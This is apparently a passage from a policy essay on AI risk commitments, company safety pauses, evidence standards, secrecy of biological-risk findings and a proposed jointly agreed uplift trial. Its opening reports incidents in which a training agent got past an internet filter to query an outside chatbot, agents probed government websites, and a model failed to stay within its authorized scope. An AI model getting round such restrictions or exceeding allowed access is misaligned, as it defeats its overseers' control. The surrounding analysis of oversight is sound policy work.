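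On September 20 an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead tied the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), said the company had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

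These decisions were expensive, and nobody had died, so it evidently doesn't take a catastrophe to make a company stop. But OpenAI was reacting to events and had not announced beforehand that an escape of this kind would halt training for a set time or until its models passed a set test. According to the Associated Press, it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and outsiders cannot check how confident a company is.

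OpenAI's written rule gives outsiders little more to check. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days after rating it Critical in cyber. The 2024 version of its policy barred it from developing a model whose risk was still Critical after safeguards. OpenAI revised the policy in 2025, and it limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so it may have complied with either version. But that depends on how well the safeguards work, which OpenAI judged itself.

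After dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the company's security and its models' alignment, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei (2026) announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 30. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

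The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay had happened, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to continue. The post finds one outside check in the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which mentions a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk.

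Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted far more than six weeks. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Because he objects to the size of the response, better proof that Anthropic had paused would not answer his objection.

Neither company carried out a complete if-then commitment. Anthropic wrote down a condition for pausing but withdrew it before any model met it. Both companies later paused without having said in advance what would make them do so.

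### Who must produce the evidence?

Governments could write such commitments into law, but first someone has to produce the evidence. Bommasani and his sixteen co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, proposed four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

1. A list of the ways AI could cause harm.
2. Research on the marginal risk of each.
3. A list of possible policies.
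4. A blueprint that recommends policies for different conditions in society.

The blueprint is an if-then commitment for governments. If researchers filled it in, skeptics and supporters of precaution could both see which findings would lead to which laws. But the four milestones don't require anyone to produce the findings, and the companies hold much of the relevant information.

Casper and colleagues objected that existing work arguably meets some of the milestones. For example, an AI risk repository had listed the risks before Bommasani and his co-authors asked for such a list. Casper's group feared that people could use such vague milestones to delay action.

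They would start instead with rules that make developers document and report, which in the food industry would mean nutrition labels and not bans on ingredients. They list 15 objectives, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| An institution | Set up an institute to study risks and test AI systems |
| Nine kinds of documentation | Make developers register advanced models and document their intended uses, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures |
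| Two ways to use the documents | Publish redacted versions and give officials full ones; let courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors' |
| Three other sources of evidence | Require labels on AI-generated content and reports of incidents; protect whistleblowers |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 objectives, and the United States and Britain met one each.

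Skeptics might worry that these rules are a first step toward bans. Casper and colleagues reply that if bans follow, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. That is a strong reply to someone like Lofgren, who complained of too little evidence, but a weaker one to Andreessen, who objects to the remedy.

Several recent laws and agreements do part of what Casper and colleagues wanted:

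- California's SB 53 makes leading developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Williams and Freund note that it also requires quarterly risk reports.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar requirement for a published framework.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for safety and security reports, and Casper and colleagues credit the EU with requiring incident reports.
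- The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, although it is voluntary (the Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).
- Anthropic committed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it.

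These measures mostly cover who must look for danger and who must be told about it, and much less what must happen when someone finds it. Amodei's November essay goes further. As Mathur describes it, he wants developers to assess the risks before they train a new leading model or use it internally, and regulators to have the power to block a model after independent testing.

That power would depend on how much proof a regulator needed. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the bill set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. So unless the law specified what finding was enough, the two sides would keep arguing over the evidence after it passed.

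### Evidence that nobody can publish

The most persuasive biological evidence would also be the most dangerous to release. A report that a chatbot had led a beginner through every step to a deadly virus would settle much of the dispute, but its details would help others do the same. Companies also keep some evidence secret to protect their methods, and governments classify what they know about weapons programs.

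The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 50 experts that the federation held with the Future of Life Institute, which paid for it. Several participants suggested publishing findings for the public and sending the sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. This would work only if skeptics trust someone who receives the details.

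A test agreed in advance makes secrecy less of a problem. If a skeptic has approved the design, researchers need to publish only how many people in each group succeeded, and can withhold the name of the organism and the instructions that worked. Hong and colleagues openly described the tasks, success rates and methods of the February 2026 laboratory trial, which suggests how much researchers can publish when the tasks are harmless. Secrecy becomes a serious obstacle only when someone demands a task closer to a real weapon.

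Anthropic's February policy shows how hard it is to arrange outside review of secret material. Its Risk Reports may omit information for reasons of public safety, law, privacy or commercial secrecy. According to Williams and Freund, an outside reviewer must check the omissions only if Anthropic judges them significant and the model is "highly capable", meaning it could do the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security. A model that could help a novice make a known virus might fall far below that standard, so its report could omit a lot without requiring outside review.

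### Trials that end after the model is obsolete

One participant in the federation's meeting pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models built in 2022. A law that required a trial of the latest model before taking effect would never take effect, because a newer model would always come out before the trial was done. The federation proposed a rapid testing program that would measure uplift repeatedly to track how it changes.

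Karnofsky had suggested a different kind of experiment in 2024, which new models would not make obsolete. One group of beginners could exchange messages with a human expert playing a future AI, and another group could not. If the expert's advice made no difference, that would count against the warning about chatbots in general, and Daniel couldn't object that the model was old. He could only reply that an AI might one day give better advice than a human expert.

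If the expert's advice made a large difference, Ruth would have to give up the argument that advice isn't what novices lack. The dispute would then narrow to whether a given model advises as well as the expert, which researchers can test in days by asking the model the beginners' questions. Karnofsky wrote that similar experiments were under way but that he couldn't share the details publicly, so some of what both sides needed to see was secret from the start.

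### Choosing a judge

Government institutes are one option for running the test. They can handle classified material, and Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested models that most researchers can't use. But governments have interests of their own. The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 without publishing its evidence, and institutes depend on the politicians who fund them. Casper and colleagues noted in February 2025 that a change of president might close the American institute.

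Independent organizations are freer of politics but depend on companies for access. Anthropic appoints the reviewers of its own Risk Reports, though its policy requires them to be free of major conflicts of interest. METR has shown that an outside body can disagree usefully with a company. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the method behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A skeptic could still object that METR helped design the system it now checks, because Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with it in 2023. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but a judge has to be acceptable to people who already distrust that system.

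A study that both sides design together answers this objection best, because neither can later blame the other for the design. Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to agree on indicators with their opponents and found that it takes a lot of work before any test can begin. When a co-author of *AI 2027* wrote them a long reply, they found that he considered quite different questions decisive. They had more success with moderated conversations, because each side could ask what the other meant. They had held eight to ten of these in a year.

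Nobody appears to have run such a joint study on biological misuse. It would not have to be very expensive. Suppose Ruth and Daniel design a trial with 300 beginners who have a chatbot and 300 who have only the internet. If about 7 percent succeed without AI, as in February 2026, a trial of this size has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 14 percent. At the February trial's cost per person, it would cost about $7.5 million. Before it starts, they sign the following:

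| Gain with AI | What they have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points or more | Ruth supports a law that requires testing before release |
| 5 to 15 points | Neither claims victory, and they repeat the trial with a newer model |
| Less than 5 points | Daniel stops citing novices as a reason to restrict models of this generation |

The numbers are illustrative, though Righetti also used a 15-point gain as an example. The measured gain would usually be within about 5 points of the true one, which is precise enough to distinguish the top row from the bottom one. The agreement also has to deal with objections that Ruth and Daniel would otherwise raise later. Ruth accepts beforehand that the researchers will supply the laboratory. Daniel agrees not to call the model outdated until a newer one does clearly better on a quick written test that he and Ruth have chosen.

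The agreement would bind only the two people who signed it. Another skeptic could fairly ask for a different test, as could a proponent of precaution who worries about trained biologists rather than beginners. The agreement could change a law only if people whose opinions legislators follow signed it, and those people give up the most by promising in advance to accept a result they may not like.
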